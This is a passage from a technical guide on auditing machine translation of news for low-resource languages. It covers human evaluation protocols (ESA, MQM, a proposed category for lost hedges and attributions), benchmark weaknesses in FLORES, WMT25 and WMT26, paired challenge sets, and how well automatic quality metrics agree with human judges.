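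In ESA the evaluator sets the score directly, so an evaluator who notices the missing hedge in the grain story can give that translation 20. But the scale combines meaning and style, so a score of 70 could mean ten clumsy phrases or one false report of a government decision. The highlighted errors don't show which, because "major" covers both text that misrepresents the source and text that is merely hard to understand. To find out how often a system loses hedges, a bilingual reader would have to reread every highlighted passage, which would take up the auditor's scarcest resource in a low-resource language, bilingual readers' time.

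*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version with clearer instructions, in which the evaluator sees several translations of the same document side by side. Evaluators must mark any unsupported extra text as a major error, highlight a "missing" tag where the translation omits something important, and give a passage in the wrong language a score of 0. The score moves in steps of five, with a description for each band. A score of 85 or more requires "complete meaning transfer", so the distorted grain story should score below 85 if the evaluator notices the distortion.

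Zouhar and colleagues tested the method with professional translators on English–Japanese output from nine systems and a human translator. Showing three translations at once cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds overall, and from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news. Evaluators also agreed with each other more. A strong translation slightly lowered the scores of those shown beside it, by about half a point on average.

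Seeing "may have approved" next to "approved" should make a lost hedge easier to spot, but only if at least one system kept the hedge. If all three share the tendency toward confident prose, the comparison makes the loss look normal. Evaluators also marked fewer errors overall when they saw three translations (1.5 per passage) than when they saw one (1.9). Some of the missing marks may have been mistaken ones that the comparison prevented, but an auditor looking for rare and serious errors can't assume so. The clearer instructions seem more promising for this purpose. In a smaller test with one translation on the screen, they raised marked errors from 2.8 to 3.5 per passage, and evaluators took about 16 seconds longer.

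WMT26, held in Budapest in October 2026, adopted the contrastive method. Its target languages included Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian (WMT, 2026). The human marks also serve as the answer key for a companion task in which programs find errors automatically. For that task, WMT (2026) makes the error category optional and ignores it in the results. Each passage has a single field for omissions, so a program that detects both the missing hedge and the missing officials can report only one omission. To turn a program's marks into a score, the organisers subtract 2.5 points for a minor error and 10 for a major one. Under those weights, the clumsy grain translation would score 75 and the distorted one 80, even with two major errors.

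*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* introduced a competing protocol, RATE, and tested it with expert evaluators on English–Russian translations. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), RATE has five levels of severity, separates errors that affect meaning from those that don't, and scores accuracy and fluency separately. The distorted grain translation could then get the higher fluency score, but its lower accuracy score would still be visible. RATE would still not show whether the accuracy error involved a number, a hedge or a source.

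### Where a lost hedge belongs

A separate accuracy score helps only if evaluators count a lost hedge as an accuracy error, and current definitions don't make clear whether they should. Smartling's *What is MQM*, a help page from another translation software company, defines accuracy errors as failures to match the "propositional content" of the source. Linguists often distinguish a proposition from how strongly the speaker commits to it, as the claim record does. On that reading, translating "may have approved" as "approved" preserves the proposition, so it is not an accuracy error. A list of MQM error types posted to a W3C mailing list defines accuracy more broadly, to include changes in intended meaning, which would cover lost hedges.

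If the evaluator chooses accuracy, several subtypes fit. The missing "may" suggests omission, the wrong verb suggests mistranslation, and the claim is stronger than in the source, which is close to over-translation. Attribution errors also fall under different subtypes. Dropping "two officials said" is an omission, replacing the officials with "the government" is a mistranslation, and turning "health minister Lena Moru" into "an official" is an under-translation. A tally by subtype would split these errors across categories, so an editor reading it would not see that the system regularly misreports who said what.

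Added commentary is easier to classify because it is an addition. But the "addition" label covers both a harmless added word, such as "shop" in "Al's shop", and a model's opinion inserted into a president's speech.

Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed typologies of meaning errors in generated text and found almost complete agreement that the three top-level types are omission, addition and substitution. These types describe what happened to the content, but a news editor needs to know what a reader will wrongly believe. For example, one omission may remove a repeated detail, while another may present a rumour as fact.

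More detailed typologies can spread hedging errors across even more categories. Magdy and colleagues developed one such typology, LQM, for Arabic dialects, and arranged it by level of language. A missing "perhaps" would be an omission, under semantics, while a mistranslated verb mood goes under grammar. The phrase *in sha' Allah*, literally "God willing", can mean "maybe" or "hopefully" depending on how the speaker uses it, and failing to recognise this goes under pragmatics, the study of meaning in context. These distinctions are useful to a linguist who wants to know why a model failed, but the news reader loses a hedge in each case.

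### A proposed extension for news

MQM allows additions of this kind. Its community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is updating the framework for generative AI and supports extensions for particular languages and types of content. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* describes an extension for East Asian languages, created partly because evaluators found the rules for marking omissions ambiguous.

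The extension below is this reference's own proposal. It is not part of MQM or ISO 5060, and nobody has tested it. It adds four subtypes under accuracy, one for each column of the claim record except the proposition, which the existing subtypes already cover.

| Subtype | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Slight shift within the same broad band | A possibility becomes a fact, or a fact becomes a possibility | A major shift in an accusation, or in advice that affects safety |
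| Attribution | The source is vaguer but readers can still identify it | The source disappears or changes | A named person appears to make a claim that he or she did not make |
| Quotation | A filler word changes inside quotation marks | Quotation marks enclose a paraphrase | The quoted words reverse or invent the speaker's position |
| Stance and commentary | A slightly loaded word, such as "insisted" for "said" | An opinion that readers could take for the reporter's | An opinion inserted into someone else's statement |

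The evaluator would work from a claim record that somebody made before seeing the translation, and follow these rules:

- Choose the label by what a reader would wrongly believe, whatever happened to the wording. A missing "may" and a wrong verb ending are both certainty errors.
- Mark each affected column of each claim once. The distorted grain sentence therefore gets two marks, for certainty and attribution.
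- Record whether certainty rose or fell, because some models weaken claims more often than they strengthen them.
- Do not mark a translation that keeps an ambiguity of the source, or that uses the agreed default where the target grammar forces a choice.
- Report these errors separately from style. A major or critical one fails the translation, however good the rest is, once a second evaluator has confirmed it.

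Under these rules, the distorted grain translation fails with two major errors. The faithful one passes, and an editor gets a list of ten phrases to improve.

The extension is needed even though any MQM user can already give accuracy errors a higher weight. A higher weight would also raise the penalty for "food of the road", the Swahili mistranslation of "street food", which is an accuracy error but misleads nobody. And with any fixed weight, enough awkward phrases will outweigh the distortion.

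A more serious objection is that finer labels are harder to apply consistently. Belem and colleagues found that people agreed only weakly about which of two English sentences sounded more certain. An automatic fail that depends on such a judgment will sometimes reject a good translation, so the rule requires a second evaluator. For the same reason, the boundary for "major" lies between a possibility and a fact, where evaluators should disagree less often than between "may" and "might well".

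### How far evaluators agree

The best recent figures for under-resourced varieties come from Magdy and colleagues. Two evaluators independently marked the same 377 translations between English and Arabic dialects. The table gives their agreement as F1, which is 1 if their marks match completely and 0 if none match. The figures for category, severity and detailed type cover only errors that both evaluators located.

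| What had to match | F1 |
|---|---|
| Location, with any overlap | 0.82 |
| Location, exactly | 0.44 |
| Broad category | 0.66 |
| Severity | 0.63 |
| Detailed error type | 0.48 |
| Location, detailed type and severity | 0.39 |

The evaluators mostly noticed the same problems but often described them differently. After correcting for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.68 for broad category but only 0.43 for severity. Their uncorrected agreement on severity was almost as high as on category, but with only three levels of severity, two people will often match by chance. Severity ratings are therefore a weak basis for the score in the grain example, which depends on whether the evaluator calls one error minor or major.

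ESA scores also vary between evaluators and when one person scores the same translation twice. In the smaller English–Japanese test by Zouhar and colleagues, two evaluators scoring the same passage differed by an average of 15.9 points with the older ESA instructions and 13.4 with the new ones. When the same person scored a translation twice, the scores differed by 5 to 6 points. In the main test, which had different evaluators and systems, the average difference between two people was 20.0 points with one translation on the screen and 17.0 with three. Yet the average scores of the five best translators, one of them human, were within about 5 points of each other.

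Averages over many passages can show which system is better, because individual differences tend to cancel out. But an auditor can learn little about a particular article from a single score of 70, and needs to look at the marked errors to know whether the article is safe to publish.

Narrower questions might produce better agreement. "Who vouches for this claim in the translation?" has a more definite answer than "Is this translation accurate?" Tosun's bilingual participants often missed lost evidentials when asked the second question. An auditor could test this by having two evaluators mark 50 passages with the ordinary instructions and another 50 with the claim record, then comparing how often they agree in each set.

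### Disputed dialects and spellings

Magdy and colleagues began by applying ordinary MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Evaluators marked 6,113 errors and labeled 60% of them "mistranslation". They used the label for any error that had no better category, including a proverb that failed in translation, a missed polite form of address, and an answer in the wrong dialect.

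LQM divides these errors among six levels: social use of language, pragmatics, semantics, grammar, writing conventions, and technical faults such as garbled characters. When the models translated from a dialect into English, between 68% and 92% of errors concerned meaning. One model translated an Egyptian phrase for two pairs of women's socks as "Two girly yellow and red drinks", because the dialect word for socks resembles the standard word for drinks. When the models translated into a dialect, between 40% and 82% of errors concerned social use, mostly because the models wrote Modern Standard Arabic or another dialect.

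The source texts were television dialogue, but Arabic news is normally written in Modern Standard Arabic, so a Mauritanian reader may find a standard translation of a wire report normal. The same translation would fail as a radio script for listeners who know only the dialect. In Romansh, the wrong variety could leave readers unable to follow the story. Evaluators can't determine from the text alone which variety is required or how serious an error is, so the specification has to name the variety and set the severity of departures from it.

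When a single score combines all errors, complaints about dialect can swamp the evidence about faithfulness. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a competition in automatic error detection, uses LQM's six levels for translations from English into five dialects. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (Abusaleh, Verma and Mehler, 2026) reports that 57.9% of the errors marked in the competition's training data concern social use and 24.3% concern meaning. If all errors had the same severity, a combined score would depend more than twice as much on whether the system wrote the right dialect as on whether it kept the meaning.

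Spelling raises a similar problem, because Arabic dialects have no fully standard spelling. Magdy and colleagues accepted any form that native evaluators recognised as normal in text messages and on social media. This avoids penalising a system for choosing one common spelling over another, but it makes the judgement depend heavily on each evaluator's habits. Writing conventions accounted for 12.4% of errors in translations into Palestinian Arabic and none in translations into Mauritanian Arabic. Different people evaluated each dialect, so some of the gap may reflect how strict they were.

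For news, agreeing on a short list of accepted spellings before marking starts would prevent most of these arguments. Markers can record other unusual spellings without penalty unless they change a name, a number or the meaning of a word. In Cusco Quechua, for example, the suffixes *-mi* and *-si* differ by one letter but indicate different sources of information, so confusing them could be an attribution error.

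### Too few evaluators, or the wrong ones

Magdy and colleagues planned to test translation into seven dialects but had to drop Jordanian and Yemeni because they could not find enough qualified native translators. Both dialects have millions of speakers, and an auditor working on a smaller language may find only one evaluator or none.

One evaluator can still do useful work, but measuring agreement takes at least two, and a buyer who doesn't read the language can't settle a dispute. When the WMT24 organisers questioned the Hindi reference translations, the agency that supplied them insisted they were flawless. Human evaluation later placed them in the third group of translations. Hindi has enough independent evaluators to settle such a dispute, but with Maasai the organisers might have had to accept the agency's claim.

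An auditor with only one evaluator can have that person mark some of the same passages again a few weeks later to check how stable the judgments are. The auditor can also mix in control passages with known errors. WMT already has all its evaluators mark a fixed set of translations to measure their reliability, as Lavie and colleagues describe. For a news audit, the control set should include fluent translations with a missing hedge or a changed source, because an evaluator can be excellent at spotting bad grammar and still miss these errors.

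Training materials are also uneven. Zouhar and colleagues provide practice exercises for 18 languages, including Northern Sámi, Kazakh and Egyptian Arabic, but all the exercises use translations into English because this lets the designers control the errors. Someone who will evaluate Sámi output therefore practises on English output and has to work out alone what counts as a minor or major error in Sámi.

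An evaluator who knows the source language poorly is more dangerous than a strict or lenient one, because their mistakes all favour fluent translations. Someone who half understands a Kashmiri report will notice every awkward phrase in the English version but may miss that it presents a rumour as fact. In the grain example, this evaluator would deduct ten points from the faithful translation and none from the distorted one. Adding more evaluators with the same weakness would raise agreement and make the result look more trustworthy.

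When nobody knows both languages well, two people can divide the work. The first, who reads the source language fluently, fills in the claim record in a language they share. The second, who reads the target language fluently, fills in another record from the translation alone. The auditor compares the records, and somebody returns to the texts wherever the records differ. Neither person has to be a good translator, and the second cannot use knowledge of the original to fill gaps in the translation.

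The shared language is the weak point. If the first person writes the record in English, a Quechua hearsay ending may disappear before anyone looks at the translation. The record form should therefore include a field for how the reporter knows each claim, with "the text does not say" as an allowed answer. The method also takes two people for each article, so it suits a small sample of important stories better than a daily feed.

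## Choosing test material for low-resource languages

A translation benchmark is a fixed set of source texts that many systems translate so that people or software can compare the results. Most benchmarks include reference translations. An auditor who has two bilingual evaluators for a few days may want to use a benchmark because its makers have already found the texts and paid the translators. Whether the results apply to news translation depends on how the makers chose and translated those texts.

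### How a benchmark is built

To build a test set, developers collect source texts, split them into sentences or longer passages, and hire translators to write the references. Reviewers usually check a sample. The best-known example for low-resource languages is FLORES-200, which Meta released with NLLB-200 in 2022. Its English sentences come from Wikinews, Wikijunior's children's books and Wikivoyage's travel guides, and translators put the same sentences into about 200 languages.

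An auditor should check which language the test text was originally written in. The Ayacucho Quechua text in FLORES-200, for example, was translated from English. To translate it into English, a model has to recover an English sentence from Quechua that follows it closely, which is easier than translating a report by a Quechua journalist. The translator also had to choose the evidentials, since the English seldom showed how the writer knew something. The paper that introduced NTREX-128, a news benchmark in 128 languages, recommends using it only for translation out of English. WMT uses only source texts originally written in the source language.

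Even small changes in subject matter affect scores too. Setiawan, Merx and Lau, in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026), studied Dhao, an Indonesian language with no digital text except the New Testament. They trained a system on the New Testament and compared its output with reference translations using chrF++, which measures overlap in sequences of letters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 36.17 on New Testament text and 27.11 on the Old Testament. A good score on scripture is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will translate news, such as a report on a budget vote.

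Short passages make some errors impossible to test. Consider two invented sentences: "The district hospital released new figures on Friday. Eleven people have died." A system that receives only the second sentence cannot identify the hospital as the source of the death toll. Whole articles provide the missing context, but some models struggle to translate them whole. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had language models translate whole documents, and switched to single paragraphs whenever a model failed to keep the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the text as whole documents, but Llama 3.1 8B translated only 27.1% that way.

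Finally, if the test texts and their reference translations were online when a developer gathered training data, a high score may partly reflect memory. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenWHO*, built a health benchmark from World Health Organization courses that had been behind a login page. They searched Google and two large public collections of web text for sentences from the courses, and found only the public course descriptions. This is good evidence that the course texts were not in models' training data, but such a search finds only text copied word for word, and developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data. The benchmark is now public, so each new generation of models is increasingly likely to have been trained on it. News published after a model's training data ends is safer than any published test set.

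### The main sets and their critics

| Set | Languages | Source text | Unit | Main drawback for a news audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | About 200 | English Wikinews, Wikijunior, Wikivoyage | Sentence | Long public, with faulty references in some languages |
| FLORES+ | Over 200 and growing | The same English sentences | Sentence | Corrections have reached only some languages |
| NTREX-128 | 128 | English news from WMT's 2019 test | Sentences from whole articles | Old news, suited only to translation from English |
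| WMT24++ | 55, including dialects | English news, fiction, speech, social media | Paragraph | Few small languages, and easy for strong systems |
| BOUQuET | Growing through an open project | Written for the set in eight languages other than English | Sentences in paragraphs | Not real news |
| OpenWHO | Over 20, nine of them low-resource | English health courses | Document | Teaching material, not news |
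| WMT25 | 30 pairs | Recent English, Czech and Japanese texts | Document | English news consists only of opinion articles |
| WMT26 | 23 pairs planned | Recent English, Czech and Chinese texts | Document | Ten pairs have no human reference |

Native speakers have found serious faults in FLORES. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), they reviewed the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu references and corrected inaccuracies and inconsistencies in all four. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) examined Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, and found that many of the translations fell below the benchmark's own 90% quality standard. Evaluators also found the English sentences too specialised and too centred on the English-speaking world. Copying only the names from the source earned a noticeable overlap score. Systems trained on good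 everyday text did badly on FLORES+ but well on a test closer to how people use the language.

When auditing whether translations preserve hedges, a wrong reference translation is worse than none. If the reference translator wrote "confirmed" for "may have", a system scores better for making the same mistake.

FLORES+ is the successor that volunteers maintain through the Open Language Data Initiative. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data* that the initiative accepted eight contributions to open translation data that year, seven of which extended or revised existing sets. The 2026 programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists FLORES+ additions in Chakma, Savoyard and three languages of Mozambique. The title of the Mozambican paper refers to "the Cost of Variety Conflation", the same problem that Romansh and Arabic presented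 earlier. Because the references keep changing, an auditor should record which version produced a score and shouldn't compare a Hausa result on the corrected text with an older one.

*North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere on its own translation model, describes WMT24++ as significantly easier than WMT26 and mostly "solved" by the best systems. When most systems score near the top, the remaining differences in their scores may have little to do with how well they preserve meaning.

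An auditor can test a reference set with little work before relying on it. One native speaker reads 50 references without seeing the English and notes any that are unnatural or in the wrong variety. A bilingual reader then compares another 50 with the source text, using the claim record. If several references have dropped a hedge or an attribution, the auditor can keep the source texts and discard the references, since evaluators who read both languages don't need them.

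### WMT25: two languages, two very different results

WMT25 covered 30 language pairs. People judged 16 of them, and software alone scored 15. These add up to 31 because Serbian appears on both lists, once in each script. There were 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers added, mostly large language models.

Kocmi and colleagues chose hard material for the test because strong systems had begun to do too well on ordinary text. They scored every paragraph of the news, speech and social media texts with a model that predicts, from the source alone, how badly systems will translate it, and kept the most difficult documents. For English news they took only opinion articles, which they considered more complex in language than plain reports. Human evaluators then judged about half of the test, the passages that the systems translated most differently.

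The two lowest-resource pairs were English into Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and English into Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal. Evaluators gave each passage an ESA score from 0 to 100.

| | Maasai | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Best system (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.8 | 94.9 |
| Human translation | 9.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude 4 | 7.7 | 83.2 |
| Lowest system that people judged | 0.5 | 1.7 |
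| Agreement between evaluators | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Errors marked per passage, minor and major | 0.2 and 1.2 | 1.7 and 2.0 |

The last two rows matter more than the ranking. Gemini's Maasai score is slightly higher than the professional translator's, but this doesn't show that Gemini translates better. Kocmi and colleagues call the quality of Maasai translation largely unusable, and report that systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. That explains the systems' scores but not the human translator's. The human translation may be bad, or it may use a variety or spelling that the evaluators rejected. The evaluators may also have applied the scale unusually. They marked only 1.4 errors in a typical passage of about 100 words and still scored it below 10, so they may have highlighted whole passages as one error.

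The low agreement is inconclusive because it is a correlation, and correlations tend to be low when all the scores are near the bottom. In Bhojpuri, by contrast, evaluators could easily agree that a system averaging 1.7 was worse than one averaging 94.9. Until an independent Maasai speaker has read the references, the Maasai result supports no conclusion about which system to buy.

The results for Bhojpuri are much more encouraging. Gemini scored above the human translation, and NLLB, the dedicated system, reached 75.6. But Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, which has plenty of digital text, so the result may not carry over to a language without such a relative. It also covers only translation into Bhojpuri, so it isn't direct evidence for a foreign desk that reads Bhojpuri newspapers in English.

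Professional translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. One of the six was English into Icelandic, where the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 77.6. In English into Russian, nine systems had higher average scores than the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these human translations get less revision than published books or sworn translations, and that evaluators' tastes in style may affect the scores. Different agencies also translated different languages, because each pair had its own sponsor.

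### WMT26: harder tests and fewer human references

WMT26 added Kazakh to its target languages, along with Northern Sámi, Ligurian, Ladin and several others. WMT planned to have people judge every working system, without first filtering the systems by automatic scores. It also attached instructions to the texts, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and counted failure to follow them as a translation error. A faithful translation can therefore lose points for breaking an instruction about style.

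The official rankings are in *Findings of the WMT26 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and participants' papers add detail on the results for individual languages. For Kazakh, the most useful of these papers is *In the Blind*, by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026). Ten language pairs had no human reference translation, so the team set out to build substitutes for these and six other pairs. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 3,277 documents using various prompts. The team then used automatic quality scores to choose one translation of each document.

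The first version of this method chose text in the wrong language for 54 of 198 Kazakh documents (Russian in 51 cases) and 63 of 198 Belarusian documents. Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by adding a program that detects text in the wrong language and lowers its score. They still warn that for Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, some documents had no trustworthy candidate among as many as 26 translations. So even with some of the strongest models available in late 2026, the translation of an entire Kazakh document can fail.

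Human evaluators at WMT26 later scored the finished substitutes. When the method had kept a translation by a leading general model, the substitute scored within two points of the strongest systems. Substitutes that used a translation by a smaller open model built for translation scored 14 to 17 points below those systems, and 24 points below on transcripts of speech.

Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin have so little text that some teams turned to older methods. The WMT26 programme includes a Northern Sámi entry built from dictionaries and translation rules, and a Ligurian and Ladin entry whose title refers to the "Limits of LLM Adaptation". Earlier in 2026, a study in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* tested several small language models on six regional languages of Italy, including Ligurian. The models struggled to translate in both directions,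 and training one of them further worked no better than simply asking it for a translation.

When human references are scarce, machine-made ones can be good enough to rank systems, but they may favor a system that helped write them. Kanojia and colleagues took passages that had both a machine-made reference and a human translation written from scratch. They ranked 30 systems by overlap with each kind of reference and compared both rankings with the human judges' ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the ranking from machine-made references scored 0.83 and the ranking from human references scored 0.82. But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the machine-made references, came first by overlap with them and only eighth in the human evaluation.

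People who make references by correcting machine output may miss errors in fluent sentences. An editor may leave "the ministry approved the sale" in place, for example, even if the source says it reportedly did. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic rater gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 among all WMT26 entries, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the rater may score text higher when it stays close to the source's structure. Neither explanation shows which kind of reference keeps more hedges, which is what matters for an audit.

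### Language models, dedicated systems and document context

OpenWHO contains 2,978 documents and 26,824 sentence pairs. For their main experiment, Merx and colleagues used one course on hand hygiene, translated from English into nine languages, including Somali, Sinhala, Tetun and Kazakh. They ran the same comparison on the fiction and news parts of WMT24++ in Bulgarian, Serbian, Swahili, Tamil and Zulu. The table gives average chrF++ scores.

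| Text | NLLB 54B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 50.52 | 55.32 | 49.38 | 48.01 |
| Fiction | 43.00 | 50.66 | 46.88 | 44.45 |
| News | 53.58 | 54.83 | 51.40 | 50.71 |

Merx and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that language models consistently outperform dedicated systems. The conclusion holds for Gemini, but the two open models did better only on fiction. On health and news, both lost to NLLB, a dedicated system from 2022. Newer language models have probably widened Gemini's lead, but a small open model run on a newsroom's own computers may not beat an old dedicated system.

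They also compared five ways of supplying context. In three, the model translated one sentence at a time, given only that sentence, the sentence and its two neighbours, or the whole document. In the other two, it translated the whole document at once, with or without a second pass to correct its own work. Context helped the strongest models most. The gains were largest in health and fiction and smaller in news.

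Context still matters for news. Most sentences in a report can stand alone, so giving a system the rest of the article barely changes its average score across all sentences. But a few sentences depend on context, including those whose source appears in the previous sentence. If the newsroom will use a system on whole articles, an auditor should test it that way and assess the context-dependent sentences separately.

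### What an average hides

A benchmark average can stay high while a system loses many of its hedges, because hedges are a small part of any text. The effect on the average depends on four numbers: the hedges in the test (*h*), the share that the system loses (*q*), the points that an evaluator deducts from a passage for a lost hedge (*c*), and the number of passages (*n*). If each lost hedge falls in a different passage, then:

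drop in average = *h* × *q* × *c* / *n*

The English news in WMT25 has 364 sentences in 94 passages, and people judged about half of that. If one sentence in ten contained a hedge (a rate assumed for illustration), evaluators would see about 18 hedges in 47 passages. If a system lost half of them and each loss lowered a passage's score by ten points, its news average would fall by 18 × 0.5 × 10 / 47, or 1.9 points. Its average across the whole test, which also includes fiction, speech and social media, would fall by about half a point if those texts lost no hedges. In Bhojpuri, 2.3 points separated Gemini from the human translation, so a system could present half of the hedged claims in the news as facts and still finish first.

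Counting lost hedges directly in the same passages would help, but 18 is too few for a precise estimate. If nine were missing, the true rate of loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 71%.

WMT25's use of opinion articles makes it an even weaker test of attribution. Columnists mostly speak in their own voice, while a news report may credit a ministry, a hospital and two witnesses within a few paragraphs. WMT26 also contains little news. In the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues worked on, 259 of the 3,277 documents were news, 30 were fact-checks and 2,090 were transcripts of speech.

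### Building a paired challenge set

WMT (2026) runs a separate track for challenge sets, which it calls test suites, because serious errors can be "hidden in the average". A challenge set concentrates on one kind of error, so even a small one can be informative. Two recent examples in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* are a Luxembourgish set with 896 items covering 36 features of the language and an English–Marathi set with just 54 sentence pairs whose meaning depends on punctuation.

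The most useful test set for hedges and attribution consists of nearly identical items that differ only in certainty or only in source. The following four sentences are invented.

| | Stated as fact | Stated as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter vouches | The dam failed because of the repairs. | The dam may have failed because of the repairs. |
| Engineer vouches | Engineer Sara Deng said the dam failed because of the repairs. | Engineer Sara Deng said the dam may have failed because of the repairs. |

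Sentences in the same row differ only in certainty, and sentences in the same column differ only in source. If a system translates "failed" and "may have failed" the same way, the cause cannot be an unusual word for "dam", since both sentences contain it.

A system passes a pair only if it gets both sentences right, which prevents it from earning credit by treating every sentence the same way. A system that never writes "perhaps" gets every factual sentence right and every hedged one wrong, so it scores 50% on individual sentences but passes no pairs. A system that always writes "perhaps" gets the same scores. A system that keeps 80% of hedges and adds an unwanted one to 10% of factual sentences is expected to pass 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of pairs if the two kinds of error are independent.

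The items should come from the kind of news that the system will translate, and building them takes some care:

1. Local journalists write or choose short passages of three or four sentences. For translation out of the low-resource language, they write in that language from the start, so that the hedges and evidentials are authentic.
2. They vary the form of the hedge. English items should include "may", "reportedly", "appears to" and "has not ruled out", because a system may keep one and lose another. In some passages the source should appear a sentence before the claim.
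3. A pair in a language with evidentials can differ by one ending, such as *-mi* and *-si* in Cusco Quechua or *-DI* and *-mIş* in Turkish.
4. Two other native speakers check that both versions sound natural and differ only as intended. They also write down in advance which translations are acceptable, including the agreed default where the target grammar forces a choice.
5. The system translates each version in a separate session, so that it can't notice the contrast.
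6. Evaluators see the translations in random order, without the partner sentence, and record how certain each claim is and who vouches for it. Asking only whether the translation is accurate would invite the mistakes that Tosun's bilingual readers made.

At WMT25, evaluators spent an average of 57 seconds on a Maasai passage and 97 on a Bhojpuri one, and most of those passages were longer than the ones in this test. At that pace, one person could evaluate 100 pairs, or 200 passages, in roughly three to five and a half hours, although filling in two fields instead of giving a score may change the speed. If a system fails none of the 100 pairs, its true failure rate on pairs of this kind could still be as high as about 3%. An auditor who wants separate results for "may", "reportedly" and attribution therefore needs 100 pairs for each, or has to accept rougher estimates.

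Language models can help draft such items, and WMT allows this as long as the test makers describe it and avoid bias. Drafting works better in English than in the low-resource language. A model that writes poor Wolof will produce unnatural source sentences, and its translations of its own sentences may look better than its translations of real journalism.

An auditor who submits a challenge set to WMT gets it translated by many systems at no cost. In 2026 the organisers began accepting any language pair and a custom prompt for each item, so a submission could include both the default request and the explicit instruction to keep every hedge. Reference translations are optional. The 2026 programme lists eight challenge sets, on subjects such as legal terms, gender bias and refusals to translate. None of their titles mentions certainty or attribution.

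WMT publishes every source sentence, after which developers can train on them. Keeping half of the pairs private protects against this, as long as the auditor doesn't paste those pairs into services that may store user input for training. Changing the names, places and events between audits also helps.

Estimating the share of hedges that readers lose requires a sample of what the system published, because the test's pass rate doesn't measure it. If the test's makers chose difficult forms on purpose, a system that fails 28% of the pairs may distort a far smaller share of claims in an ordinary day's news.

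## How far automatic quality scores can be trusted

Two bilingual evaluators can judge a few hundred passages in a day or two, but a busy translation service can publish that many in an hour. An automatic rater, meaning any program that scores translations or marks their errors, can check all of them. Published tests show that these raters are fairly good at telling which of two systems is better on average, but much worse at telling which of two translations of the same passage is better. There seems to be no published test of whether they detect when a translation drops a hedge.

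### Four kinds of rater

The oldest kind measures overlap with a reference translation. A common example is chrF, which removes the spaces and compares every run of one to six characters. Precision, *P*, is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation. Both are averages over the six lengths, and the formula gives recall more weight:

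chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "The ministry may have approved the sale". Without punctuation, two possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | *P* | *R* | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry approved the sale | 0.89 | 0.68 | 71.7 |
| Perhaps the ministry approved the sale | 0.67 | 0.67 | 67.2 |

The translation without the hedge scores higher because nearly everything in it also appears in the reference, whereas "perhaps" shares few letter sequences with "may have". YiSi-1 and BERTScore reduce this problem by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The partial match between "perhaps" and "may" can then raise the score somewhat.

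The second kind is a trained scorer such as COMET-22, which converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and calculates a score from them. Its developers trained it to reproduce scores that people gave translations at earlier WMT conferences. Its scores therefore reflect what those evaluators penalised in the languages they evaluated.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation by comparing it with the source, without a reference translation. COMETKiwi works much like COMET but leaves the reference out, and Google's MetricX-25 can run with or without one. A newsroom needs a method like this for daily use because new stories don't have reference translations.

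The fourth kind is a general language model with a prompt. GEMBA is a family of such prompts. Some produce a score, and others produce a list of errors and their severity, much like a human MQM evaluator's. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a version with three passes. The accuracy pass includes the source and the translation. The fluency and consistency passes include only the translation, so that the source can't influence judgments about language. A program then adds up the severities of the errors.

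### Ranking systems is easier than judging a passage

The WMT25 evaluation task compared 48 automatic raters with human judges. Lavie and colleagues report two main figures for each rater, one for ranking whole translation systems and one for judging single passages.

The system figure depends on how sure the human scores and the rater's scores each make us that one system beats another. For every pair of systems, a statistical test gives a value *p* between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the first is almost certainly better and 1 means that the second is. The agreement for that pair is:

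1 − |*p*(human) − *p*(rater)|

The passage figure measures how often the rater agrees with the human evaluator about which of two translations of the same passage is better, or whether they are tied. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Rater | What it uses | Ranking systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | Source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
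| GEMBA v2 | Source, translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation, reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | All three | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, source-only mode | Source, translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | Source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Translation-only baseline | Translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
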